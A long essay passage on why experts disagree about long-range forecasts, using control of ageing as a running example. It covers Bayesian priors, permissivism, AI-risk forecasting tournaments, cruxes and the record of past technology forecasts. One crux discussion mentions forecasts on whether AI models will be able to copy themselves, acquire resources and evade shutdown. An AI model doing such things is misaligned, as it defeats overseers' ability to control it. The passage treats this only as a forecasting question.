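The computer engineer Wei Dai questioned the second premise. The LessWrong post *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* describes his example of a programmer who flips a coin to decide whether a robot will believe that other coins land heads with probability 2/3 or 1/3. Pre-rationality requires the robot to think that heads is more likely in the worlds where it received the 2/3 prior. The robot knows this is false, because the programmer's coin has no effect on other coins. It obeys every ordinary rule of probability, but it can't satisfy Hanson's condition without changing its prior or believing something false about its origin.

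Hanson can reply that the robot should change its prior, since it knows that a coin flip chose it. Dai's better objection is that Hanson doesn't explain how. The robot might move to 1/2, but the condition doesn't require that number. It would also be satisfied if both sisters moved to 30 percent, or both to 10. Dai also asks why a condition on pre-priors should bind people who have never had one, which is close to Gul's complaint.

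Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects the conclusion for a different reason. According to the same post, he holds that every chain of justification has to stop somewhere, so nobody can trace her beliefs back through an unbroken series of unbiased steps. Finding some bias in the process that produced a prior is therefore not enough reason to abandon it. He has a point about priors in general, but his argument gives little help to someone who knows she is more optimistic than her sister only because of one random gene.

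The third premise is weaker for experts than for siblings. A biologist's initial estimate for gene delivery comes partly from years in a laboratory, which may well make it more accurate. Hanson would call this a difference in information, which she can share. But much of what she learned is judgement that she can't put into words, so neither she nor a critic can easily separate the knowledge in her estimate from the temperament.

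Cowen and Hanson suspect that many people's priors favour themselves. They cite a survey in which 94 percent of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. Since people disapprove of such priors in others, Cowen and Hanson conclude that most disagreements are dishonest, usually through self-deception. Aaronson draws on their argument to suggest asking whether you would still defend an opinion if you had been born as someone else.

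### Whether evidence permits more than one credence

Philosophers ask a similar question about evidence. *Uniqueness* is the view that any body of evidence makes exactly one attitude to a claim rational, while *permissivism* holds that some bodies of evidence allow more than one.

Roger White gave the best-known argument for uniqueness in *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005). Suppose a juror thinks her evidence makes it rational to believe that the defendant is guilty and equally rational to believe that he is innocent. She could then skip deliberating and take a pill that gives her one of the two beliefs at random. Either belief would be rational, and she seems to have no reason to think that deliberating would be more likely to lead her to the truth. But forming a belief this way is absurd, so White concludes that the evidence can't have permitted both beliefs.

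Miriam Schoenfield replied in *Permission to Believe* (2014) that people weigh evidence by different standards, and that a person reasonably thinks her own are reliable. The juror applies her own standards when she deliberates, while the pill may well give her a belief that is wrong by those standards. She therefore regards deliberating as much the better method, even though she accepts that someone with other standards could rationally reach the opposite verdict. Schoenfield's account also explains why people needn't give up every belief that depends on where they happened to study.

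Thomas Kelly's *Evidence Can Be Permissive* (2013) emphasises how demanding uniqueness is when beliefs come in degrees. Someone who is 60 percent confident that a party will win the next election would have to regard as unreasonable anyone who has the same evidence and is 61 percent confident. Kelly also draws on William James's observation that we want both to believe truths and to avoid errors. A person who cares more about avoiding errors may reasonably suspend judgement where someone bolder believes. This second argument suits outright belief better than credence, because setting a credence doesn't involve choosing between belief and suspended judgement.

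The past cases for ageing support Kelly's side, at least for small differences. Values of N from 100 to 1,000 gave probabilities from 25 down to 4 percent for control by 2067, and nobody has a method for selecting one value in that range. Even if one value is right, as a defender of uniqueness could argue, a forecaster who can't identify it has no way of showing that a colleague's choice of 300 was irrational.

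Permissivism doesn't justify every difference between priors. White can ask Schoenfield's juror why she trusts her own standards more than those of the juror beside her, a question very close to Hanson's about the two sisters. Schoenfield can answer that everyone has to reason from some standards and that no neutral ones are available. This is convincing for standards people can't help relying on, but much less so for a particular number they could easily have chosen differently. If a forecaster picked N = 100 over N = 300 because she was in a good mood, she has no reason to defend that choice. How far she should move towards someone else's number depends on how reliable that person is.

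### How long shared evidence takes

In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that, under certain conditions, evidence eventually makes differences between priors irrelevant. Suppose two people observe the same endless stream of data and agree on which events have zero probability. Then each should be certain that their forecasts of all future data will converge.

The condition about zero probabilities applies to long-run patterns of results as well as to single claims. Someone who gives control of ageing zero probability will never change her mind, because Bayes' rule multiplies her odds by the likelihood ratio, and zero odds stay at zero. Now suppose Ann is certain that 40 percent of the drugs that work in mice will work in people, and Ben is certain that the figure is 10 percent. Each gives zero probability to the long-run record that the other expects, so no number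 of trials will make them agree.

Even when the conditions hold, convergence can be slow. Suppose the optimist at 60 percent and the sceptic at 10 percent see a series of independent results, and agree that each one is twice as likely if control of ageing is coming as if it isn't.

| Favourable results | Optimist | Sceptic | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 10% | 50 |
| 1 | 75% | 18% | 57 |
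| 3 | 92% | 47% | 45 |
| 5 | 98% | 78% | 20 |
| 8 | 99.7% | 97% | 3 |

The first result widens the gap between their probabilities, and it takes eight results to bring them within five percentage points of each other. Each result doubles both people's odds, so the optimist's odds remain 13.5 times the sceptic's. Their probabilities converge only because neither can go above 100 percent.

They may also disagree about what a result shows. Suppose the optimist thinks a striking mouse experiment is four times as probable if control is coming as if it is not, and the sceptic thinks it is equally probable either way. The optimist moves from 60 to 86 percent and the sceptic stays at 10, so the same experiment widens the gap from 50 points to 76.

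If no striking results arrive, the forecasters can learn only from the passing years, and under Davidson's formula these change their estimates slowly. After another century without success, a forecaster with N = 100 would put the chance of success in the following 41 years at 16 percent, down from 25 percent today, while one with N = 1,000 would still put it at 4 percent. Their estimates would not come within five percentage points of each other until about 2380.

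## What divides experts in practice

Experts on ageing disagree about more than the value of N. They know different things, compare ageing with different past cases, trust different kinds of argument and have careers that reward different answers. Anyone who wants to learn from their dispute has to find out which of these differences are causing it, because exchanging papers will resolve some of them but not others.

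### Where the differences come from

Disagreements are easiest to resolve when they come from different evidence. For instance, anyone with the data can check whether de Grey or Estep was right about how DNA's chemical marks change late in life. But that would not have settled most of their argument, because they also disagreed about whether such changes do any harm within a normal lifetime.

Experts who know the same facts can still disagree because they choose different reference classes. A biologist who compares work on ageing with drug development will start from a higher probability than a historian who compares it with past elixirs. They can make progress by explaining why a past case is relevant. If the historian counts the elixirs because every generation has believed itself close to success, the biologist can show what has changed since, and the historian may then give those cases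 less weight.

Experts also differ in how far they trust an argument over a trend. Olshansky's team projects from death records, while de Grey's case for escape velocity depends on a series of claims about repair. Someone who trusts trends will suspect that at least one of those claims is wrong, while a theorist will answer, as Mair did, that a trend can't be relied on once its causes change. Both approaches have had successes. Olshansky's 1990 forecast about life expectancy has largely held up, and the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nine years before the first reactor ran, when no trend pointed to one.

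People who expect a field to succeed are also more likely to enter it. A comment on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* gives the example of philosophy of religion, where most specialists are theists, but this doesn't show what philosophers in general believe. Ageing research probably has the same problem. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 young biologists give control of ageing by 2100 a 60 percent chance and the other 900 give it 10 percent, for an average of 15 percent. If a fifth of the first group and one in fifty of the second go into ageing research, the field gains 20 people from the first group and 18 from the second. The average estimate among these new researchers is about 36 percent before they have done any experiments.

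Gladyshev and colleagues surveyed people at a conference on ageing, so some of the optimism among their respondents may come from selection. That is a reason to discount a poll of specialists but not to ignore it, because specialists also know more than outsiders.

Values can affect estimates too. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on the debate about AI risk, sorts the premises on each side into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Someone who thinks very long lives would be bad for society can easily slide into thinking them unlikely, though the first view is no reason to hold the second.

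### Funding and reputation

De Grey thinks that incentives explain why so few gerontologists give dates. He made the complaint in a 2004 paper on their duty to discuss time frames publicly, and he repeats it in Green Prophet's *Why Scientists Don't Make Predictions*. Most researchers on ageing depend on government grants, and other scientists review their applications. The reviewers never have enough money to fund every application, so they look for reasons to refuse, such as an over-optimistic remark on television.

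The evidence for this is mostly de Grey's account of other people's motives. The researchers' own stated reason is that raising hopes and then disappointing them is irresponsible, and they may sincerely believe that even if it also suits their careers. Green Prophet cites the Harvard biologist David Sinclair, whose colleagues rebuked him for claiming "age reversal" in animals and who later stepped down from a leadership post. But his colleagues were objecting to a claim about existing results, not a forecast. Green Prophet also argues that the fear is misplaced because the disappointments of the war on cancer never led to a cut in the National Cancer Institute's budget. The budget did fall in 2013, but only as part of spending cuts across the federal government.

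The need for funding can also encourage early dates. De Grey has relied mainly on donors, and one observer quoted in the article doubts that they want timid work. By de Grey's own account, a funder who asks how soon the research will pay off and hears "no idea" won't give money. If so, he has a motive to name an early date, just as his colleagues have a motive to avoid naming one. His theory explains their silence, but it doesn't show that they privately expect success soon.

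Motives matter because they change the likelihood ratio of what an expert says. Suppose a scientist with no money at stake would predict a cure within thirty years 90 percent of the time if the research were going well and 10 percent of the time if it were going badly. Her prediction has a likelihood ratio of 9 and should move a listener from 20 percent to 69 percent. If her funding depends on optimism, she might make the same prediction 60 percent of the time when the research is going badly. The ratio is then 1.5, and the listener should move only to 27 percent. A gerontologist who would stay silent in either case gives the listener no evidence.

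### Four months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out whether argument can close gaps between experts on threats to humanity. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes the four-month exercise, in which 169 people took part in 2022. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons, climate and biology. The others were *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record on short-range questions. Participants forecast alone, then in teams from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments.

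Forecasters can't be paid after an extinction for having predicted it, so the institute rewarded them for accurate forecasts on nearer-term questions and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, it also used reciprocal scoring, which pays participants for guessing one another's answers.

At the end, the superforecasters' median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 0.4 percent and the specialists' was 3 percent, about eight times as high in odds. Narayanan and Kapoor cited these figures against using such numbers in policy. Humanity's survival to 2100 would also do little to show which group's estimate was better, since the likelihood ratio in the superforecasters' favour would be 0.996/0.97, or about 1.03.

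The two groups gave similar answers on subjects with a clear record, such as global warming and declarations of health emergencies. They disagreed about events that had never happened, such as engineered pandemics and global nuclear war. On AI, both thought human-level systems would probably arrive by 2100, and their forecasts for AI test scores were close. When the institute asked superforecasters to assume such systems would exist by 2070, their median probability of extinction rose only from 0.38 to 1 percent. The dispute was therefore mostly about what advanced AI would do, and less about when it would arrive.

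Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, blamed the format. Participants had to try to persuade each other on 59 questions, and he would have preferred to concentrate on a few, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. He also found that many of his colleagues remembered earlier hype about AI and saw recent progress as more of the same, so part of the disagreement was about which reference class to use.

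Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think forecasts moved little because participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when no outcome would soon prove them wrong. In support, they found that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried others were. Anyone who gives a probability for ageing in 2100 faces the same temptation. But people with different priors can reason well and still disagree widely, so the lack of movement doesn't prove bias.

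### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI, and that the superforecasters underestimated it more. Each figure below is the probability a group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
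| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four results all reflect the same surprise, the speed of progress in language models. If they were independent, multiplying their likelihood ratios would give about 65 in the specialists' favour. Because they aren't, the four together may provide little more evidence than one, as when the ultrasound scanner flags the same weld twice.

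The specialists did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the specialists' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million. The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, but were more accurate in only one. People who expect little from a technology seldom make it their career, which would explain the specialists' higher expectations, but two fields are too few to be sure.

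Over all 38 questions, the most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. This result favours people who trust trends, at least over three years, but many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly or rare events that didn't happen.

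Accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with views about the long run, so the check gave no reason to prefer either the 0.4 percent or the 3 percent estimate.

### Bringing opponents together

In 2023 the institute tried a smaller and more intensive format, an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out what would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the two groups of eleven. The sceptics had all put extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. Nine were superforecasters. The worried group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists whom the institute expected to put the risk above 10 percent. The institute found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Because the institute chose people for their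 views, the gap between the groups doesn't show how experts in general divide.

The participants spent eight weeks reading, arguing online and meeting in pairs by video, where each had to summarise the other's position. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. Both groups estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median went from 0.10 to 0.12 percent and the worried group's from 25 to 20 percent. Six of the worried group lowered their estimates, but three of the six said this was because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously.

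Misunderstanding was probably not the main problem, since each side could state most of the other's arguments. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* pointed out that the sceptics' summary of the worried group's arguments omitted the first one, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics stressed that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out. Both sides were multiplying probabilities, but for different sequences of events. Similarly, a critic of SENS multiplies the chances that each repair works, while a supporter multiplies the chances that each alternative route fails.

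Adversarial collaborations elsewhere have had mixed results. In a survey of scholars who had taken part in them, reported in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent said that beliefs had shifted, 24 percent said they had not, and 41 percent said it was complicated.

### Finding a crux

A *crux* is a sub-question whose answer would change the main estimate of at least one side in a disagreement. The participants and the institute listed about 250 possible cruxes for AI risk and turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all of which would have answers by 2030. For each question, participants estimated the chance of a yes and the chance of catastrophe given a yes. The chance of catastrophe given a no follows from those two numbers and the participant's overall estimate.

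The same method works for ageing. Let A be control of ageing by 2100, to which an optimist gives 60 percent and a sceptic 10. Let C be *robust mouse rejuvenation* by 2035. This is de Grey's milestone of trebling the remaining lifespan of normal, long-lived mice with treatment that begins at two-thirds of their usual lifespan. Then

P(A given not-C) = [P(A) − P(C) × P(A given C)] / [1 − P(C)]

Suppose the two answer as follows.

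| | Optimist | Sceptic | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the mouse milestone by 2035 | 50% | 10% | |
| Control of ageing, as of now | 60% | 10% | 50 |
| Control of ageing if mice reach the milestone | 80% | 28% | 52 |
| Control of ageing if they don't | 40% | 8% | 32 |

The formula can also be used to check whether answers are consistent. If the sceptic gave the milestone a 50 percent chance and kept his 28 percent conditional on reaching it, his overall probability would have to be at least 14 percent, not 10.

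To predict the gap in 2035, we need one probability for the milestone. The institute takes the geometric mean of the two people's odds. Their odds are 1 and 1/9, so the mean is 1/3, which is a probability of 25 percent.

0.25 × 52 + 0.75 × 32 = 37

Learning the answer should therefore narrow the gap from 50 points to 37 on average. All the narrowing comes from the case where the mice fall short, because the optimist's probability then drops by 20 points. Success would make both people more hopeful but leave them slightly further apart.

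The gap is likely to narrow only because the optimist and the sceptic disagree about how likely the mouse milestone is. Neither can expect their own estimate to rise or fall on average, since it should already include any change they expect. But the optimist expects the sceptic's estimate to rise to 18 percent on average, and the sceptic expects the optimist's to fall to 44 percent. If both had given the milestone the same probability, the expected gap would have stayed at 50 points, provided that the optimist's estimate remained higher whether or not the milestone was met. A good crux is therefore a question on which the two would bet against each other now.

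Rosenberg and colleagues call the expected effect on one person's belief the *value of information*, and the expected effect on the gap between two people's beliefs the *value of discrimination*. They calculate both on a logarithmic scale because they think a move from 0.1 to 0.2 percent often matters more than a move from 15 to 18 percent.

An expert who starts with a very low probability can't consistently expect any crux to raise it much. If she puts the probability of controlling ageing at 1 percent, she can't consistently believe that there is more than a one in ten chance of a result that would raise it to 10 percent.

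### How much the cruxes explained

The best crux for narrowing the gap about AI was whether the evaluation group METR, or a similar organisation, would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The median sceptic gave this a 1 percent chance, and the median worried participant gave it 25 percent.

A typical pair, whom the report calls Blake and Yael, started with estimates of catastrophe of 0.2 and 22.9 percent, a gap of 22.7 points. A yes answer would widen the gap to 30.3 points, and a no would narrow it to 19.2. Using Yael's 31.5 percent probability of a yes, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points. It shrinks only because Blake thinks a yes is about half as likely as Yael does. On the institute's logarithmic measure, the answer should remove about 5 percent of their disagreement, or 1.2 points.

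Answering some questions would widen the expected gap between the worried group and the sceptics. If prominent AI safety researchers halved their own estimates of the risk, the worried group would become much less worried, but most sceptics would not change their minds at all. The researchers probably won't halve their estimates, and the worried group would then grow more worried, so the expected gap widens by about a tenth. For each group, the most informative question with an answer by 2030 was whether experts of its own kind would change their minds. Similarly, a follower of de Grey might learn little if Olshansky changed his mind.

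Each question had a small effect on its own, but the combined effect is unknown because the institute didn't ask for forecasts that depended on several answers at once. Answers available by 2030 may also come too early to be much help in forecasting 2100.

Much of the remaining disagreement was about timing. Both groups expected powerful AI by 2100, with median probabilities of 90 percent for the sceptics and 88 percent for the worried group. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40 percent. But the sceptics expected the risk to be spread over centuries. Their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the worried group. The disagreement about ageing is similar, since neither side denies that ageing could be controlled.

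The groups also had different general outlooks. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived, and put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader of the summary objected that this trust reflects a general outlook only if the group trusts such arguments on other subjects too, and that otherwise it may be special pleading for one idea. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, because past trends support the other side. De Grey is in that position, since there are no rejuvenated people to extrapolate from.

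### Conditional trees

In a separate project on *conditional trees*, the Forecasting Research Institute uses AI experts' forecasts to choose the questions most informative about the final outcome and arrange them in a branching sequence. Each question is conditional on the answers before it, so a tree shows how several results would combine.

For ageing, the mouse milestone could be the first question. If mice reach it, the next might be whether the same treatments work in monkeys by 2045. Suppose the optimist, who would then be at 80 percent, gives the monkeys a 60 percent chance. If a success would raise her to 95 percent, a failure must lower her to 57.5 percent. The probability of both successes is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 percent. If the mice fall short, the monkey question would be nearly useless, and she should ask something else, such as whether any drug delays several diseases of old age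 at once in a human trial.

### Whether forecasters can name their own cruxes

All this assumes that forecasters know what their estimates depend on. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested this on language models in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* They had models forecast 59 college basketball games, nine times each, and 15 Metaculus events, about thirty times each. They defined a crux as a factual sub-question on which a model's separate forecasts took different sides and whose answer might have changed the conclusion. They compared the cruxes a model predicted in advance with those found by contrasting pairs of finished forecasts.

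When the model was asked in advance which points would divide its forecasts, its predictions matched the real cruxes less often than a random shuffle would have. Before a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, the model predicted that free throws would matter, but one point on which its forecasts split was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. Reading a single finished forecast worked better than asking in advance but still missed many cruxes.

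Some of the mismatch on the Metaculus events is unsurprising, because the models had to predict their cruxes from the question alone, while their forecasts drew on web searches. In the basketball games, though, the model used the same scouting reports to predict its cruxes and to make its forecasts.

People may describe their own views more accurately than these models do, but the result is still a reason for two experts on ageing to write out their estimates independently, part by part, and compare them before discussing what they think divides them. The comparison will miss any factor on which all the forecasts agree, however important it is. If all the gerontologists a funder consulted shared a mistaken belief about gene delivery, comparing their forecasts would not reveal it.

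## How long-range technology forecasts have turned out

The surest way to find a mistake that forecasters share is to compare their forecasts with what happened, and many forecasts made for 2000 or 2020 can now be checked. Researchers have reported that anywhere from 14 to 76 percent of them were right, and much of that spread comes from differences in how they scored the forecasts.

### Twenty-five-year forecasts about world politics

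The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, both specialists and well-informed generalists, for probabilities of political events 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023). Both groups estimated how likely countries such as Pakistan, Brazil and Sweden were to declare themselves nuclear powers, and the 1997 group also estimated whether particular borders would change or regions secede. Tetlock chose subjects in which change is slow but does happen. Over 25 years, 12 percent of the nuclear questions and 23 percent of the border questions ended in a change.

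These are the Brier scores for the 25-year forecasts, where lower is better.

| | Nuclear status | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists in the subject | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Other participants | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Giving every case the true rate of change | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Always predicting no change | 0.12 | 0.23 |

The nuclear specialists even beat a rule that used the true rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance. On average they gave a probability of 72 percent to the countries that acquired nuclear weapons and 9 percent to those that didn't, while the other participants gave 52 and 13 percent. Specialists on borders had no such advantage. This may be because a nuclear specialist in 1997 could see which governments had a weapons programme and a motive to finish it, while nobody had equally good signs to look for with secession. Gerontologists should forecast progress on ageing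 better than non-specialists to the extent that they can name similar preconditions.

The study is small, and participants spent only about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues concede that they asked easy questions about a calm period. They could also score the forecasts against only one course of history. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5 percent on average, and the other participants put it at 13 percent. The specialists scored better because no war occurred, but they would have scored worse if one had.

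The researchers also checked whether each person's probabilities for different dates were consistent. If an event has a constant chance f in each period, its chance within T periods is 1 − (1 − f)^T, so a 10 percent chance every five years becomes 41 percent over 25 years. Most participants who gave at least 10 percent for the first five years gave lower probabilities for longer periods than the formula implies. The same mistake is easy to make with ageing. Someone who thinks control of ageing has a steady 5 percent chance per decade should give it 32 percent by 2100.

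### Technology forecasts for 2000 and 2020

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 innovations that they called very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had eight judges rate the forecasts, and about 45 passed. The judges used a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?", according to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*.

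Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected that share to come true, though he admits other readings are possible. If they gave each innovation a 90 percent chance, their Brier score was 0.45, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50 percent every time.

About 80 percent of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, while no other field did better than 50 percent. The panel gave some of its highest marks to the forecast of widespread computer use in business. It gave two of its four lowest marks to forecasts of human hibernation, one for hours or days and the other for months or years.

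Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, got a much better result. They collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from publications of the 1990s, including a novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to score each one's accuracy from 0 to 1. The average was 0.76 overall, 0.87 for forecasts about gathering and processing information, and 0.65 for those about weapons, armour and vehicles. A 2025 summary by the same researchers, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, repeats the overall figure for NATO readers.

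The standard was generous, counting a forecast as entirely true if any advanced country had qualified a working system in tests, put one on sale or used one experimentally. By that standard, a single rejuvenation therapy on sale to a few hundred patients would count as success against ageing, even if it had no effect on any country's life expectancy.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) applied a much stricter test of dates. The event had to happen within 30 percent of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year, so a forecast made in 2000 for 2020 was right only if the event came between 2014 and 2026. About 38 percent of forecasts for up to ten years ahead passed, but only 14 percent of longer ones. A technology that arrived far too early counted as a miss, while Kott and Perconti would have counted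 it as a hit, so the 14 and 76 percent figures measure different skills. The more generous test is more relevant to whether doctors will control ageing by 2100, and the stricter one to predicting the year.

### Forecasting methods compared

Open Philanthropy, the funder where Muehlhauser then worked, paid for a larger check using the same 30 percent rule. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, took 761 usable forecasts of ten years or more from 16 documents and could verify 435 of them. About 35 percent of those were right. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each, and its last column covers only events that had happened by the time of the check.

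| Method | Forecasts | Share right | Average error in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending numerical trends | 80 | 48% | 5.4 |
| Extending trends by judgment | 37 | 41% | 7.3 |
| Computer and economic models | 109 | 38% | 5.0 |
| Scenarios and games | 133 | 30% | 6.7 |
| Asking experts | 61 | 16% | 10.1 |

Forecasts made by asking experts were right less often than the 21 percent Mullins estimated for random guessing, although she concluded that every method did better than guessing. Her statistical test showed only that the shortfall could be due to chance. Nearly all of the expert forecasts came from a 1964 RAND Corporation study, so their success rate mostly reflects that one project.

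She found that longer-range forecasts were no less accurate, with 34 percent right at ten years and 36 percent at more than twenty. The scoring rule probably explains some of this, because it allows a wider window for longer forecasts. The window is six years for a ten-year forecast and eighteen years for a thirty-year forecast.

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found it hard to learn much from any of these records. Old forecasts are often too vague to score. The RAND panel expected "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases by 2000, which could mean one universal vaccine or wide use of many ordinary ones. Forecasters seldom gave probabilities, so we can't tell how confident they were in the forecasts that proved wrong. There is usually no simple forecasting method to compare the forecasts with, and without one, forecasters can look skilled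 by making easy predictions, such as that the world's population will grow. Most forecasters also had little reason to try hard, since nobody planned to check their forecasts.

These are good reasons to distrust the exact percentages, but weaker reasons to distrust a pattern that recurs under different scoring rules. Albright, Fye and colleagues, and Kott and Perconti all found that forecasts about computing or information did better than the rest. In 1967 computing already had a steady trend that forecasters could extend.

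### Solar power

Energy costs allow a fairer test, because researchers can compare old forecasts with a measured price. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, did this for six technologies. They produced forecasts as if from various past years and compared them with costs in 2019. Some came from surveys of experts, and others came from two simple rules. Moore's law has cost fall by a constant percentage each year. Wright's law, which the aerospace engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, ties cost to experience:

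cost after Q units = cost of the first unit × Q^(−w)

Each doubling of total production then multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). For solar panels that factor has been about 0.8, a 20 percent fall in cost.

The rules' forecasts were closer to the 2019 costs than the experts' were, and their ranges included the true cost more often. But every method underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. For example, world solar capacity doubled about four and a half times in the decade to 2019. If prices fell 20 percent with each doubling, they would have fallen about 63 percent in total, but panel prices fell by more than 80 percent. Meng and colleagues think the likely reason is that government policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector.

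*Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that wind energy costs also fell much faster in five years than experts had predicted in a 2015 survey. When the researchers repeated the survey in 2020, the experts' forecasts of costs in 2050 were 50 percent lower than before.

The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts risk being "laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80 percent fall in price over ten years, although solar prices have fallen that much. His explanation for the cautious forecasts resembles de Grey's complaint about gerontologists, but in solar's case the price record shows that those forecasts were wrong.

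Experts can also be too optimistic about green technology, as they were about hydrogen from renewable electricity in the Persuasion Tournament. The machines that make it were still rare, so there was little experience to estimate a trend from. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of those machines, shows that equally defensible versions of Wright's law can give very different forecasts even with the same assumed learning rate. The versions differ on, for example, whether manufacturers in one region learn from those elsewhere.

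### Fusion power

Fusion, by contrast, has taken longer than forecast. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha told a United Nations conference that scientists would learn to release fusion energy in a controlled way within two decades. Seventy years later, no power station ran on fusion. In 2006, when governments signed the agreement to build ITER, a large experimental reactor in France, they expected it to start in 2016. In 2024 its managers moved the start of research to 2034.

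Underfunding partly excuses fusion researchers' missed forecasts. A 1976 US government plan gave different dates for different budgets, from a demonstration reactor by about 1990 with the largest to no reactor at all with the smallest. Actual spending fell below the smallest budget, so the plan's forecasts about funded research went untested. A forecast of what funded research would achieve differs from a forecast of when it will happen, as with the funded and dated claims about ageing. Underfunding doesn't excuse ITER's eighteen-year delay, because that project had its money.

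Fusion forecasters also had a strong trend to extrapolate. Physicists judge a fusion experiment by multiplying the fuel's density, its temperature and the time it holds its heat. That product rose by a factor of thousands between the late 1960s and the late 1990s, then stalled while the next big machine was under construction. A trend in one part of a problem isn't enough to predict when the whole problem will be solved. Steady gains in the lifespan of treated mice would be the same kind of trend for ageing.

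The contrast between fusion and solar probably has a lot to do with unit size. Factories make solar panels by the million and can improve each batch, while a fusion laboratory may build one large machine in a generation. Meng and colleagues' rules likewise forecast lower costs in 2030 for technologies made in small, repeated units. Ageing research has both kinds of unit, since a mouse study takes a few years and a trial of human lifespan takes decades.

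### Ceilings on life expectancy

Some forecasters name a limit instead of a date. *Broken Limits to Life Expectancy*, a 2002 paper by the demographers Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel, compared published ceilings on average life expectancy with actual life expectancies. In 1928, when Americans could expect to live about 57 years, the American statistician Louis Dublin calculated that average life expectancy could not exceed 64.75 years. Non-Māori women in New Zealand had already passed that limit. Forecasters kept publishing new ceilings, and populations exceeded them on average five years after publication.

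Olshansky, one of these forecasters, argued with colleagues in a 1990 paper that life expectancy at birth was unlikely to pass 85. They also wrote that life expectancy at age 50 should not exceed 35 more years unless medicine learned to slow ageing. Japanese women passed that limit in 1996 without any such treatment.

Dublin's mistake is easy to repeat. He worked out the lowest death rates that seemed achievable with the knowledge of his time, so his limit on life expectancy did not account for antibiotics and statins, which were still undiscovered. Oeppen and Vaupel instead relied on the trend in female life expectancy in the leading countries, which had risen almost linearly since 1840, by about three months a year.

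Life expectancy has since risen more slowly than that line. Japanese women could expect to live about 85 years in 2002 and about 87 in 2024, while the old rate would have added more than five years. Women in Hong Kong have overtaken them, at about 88, but are also below the line. The ceilings were too low, and Dublin's was already wrong when he published it, but the trend that discredited them was too steep for the next two decades, overshooting by about three years.

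### "It cannot be done" and "it will be done soon"

Lists of famous bad predictions mostly contain people who said something was impossible. *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past* (Kott, 2019) gives two common examples. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime science, said in 1945 that intercontinental missiles would be impossible for many years, but the Soviet Union tested one in 1957. Thomas Watson of IBM is said to have predicted a world market for about five computers.

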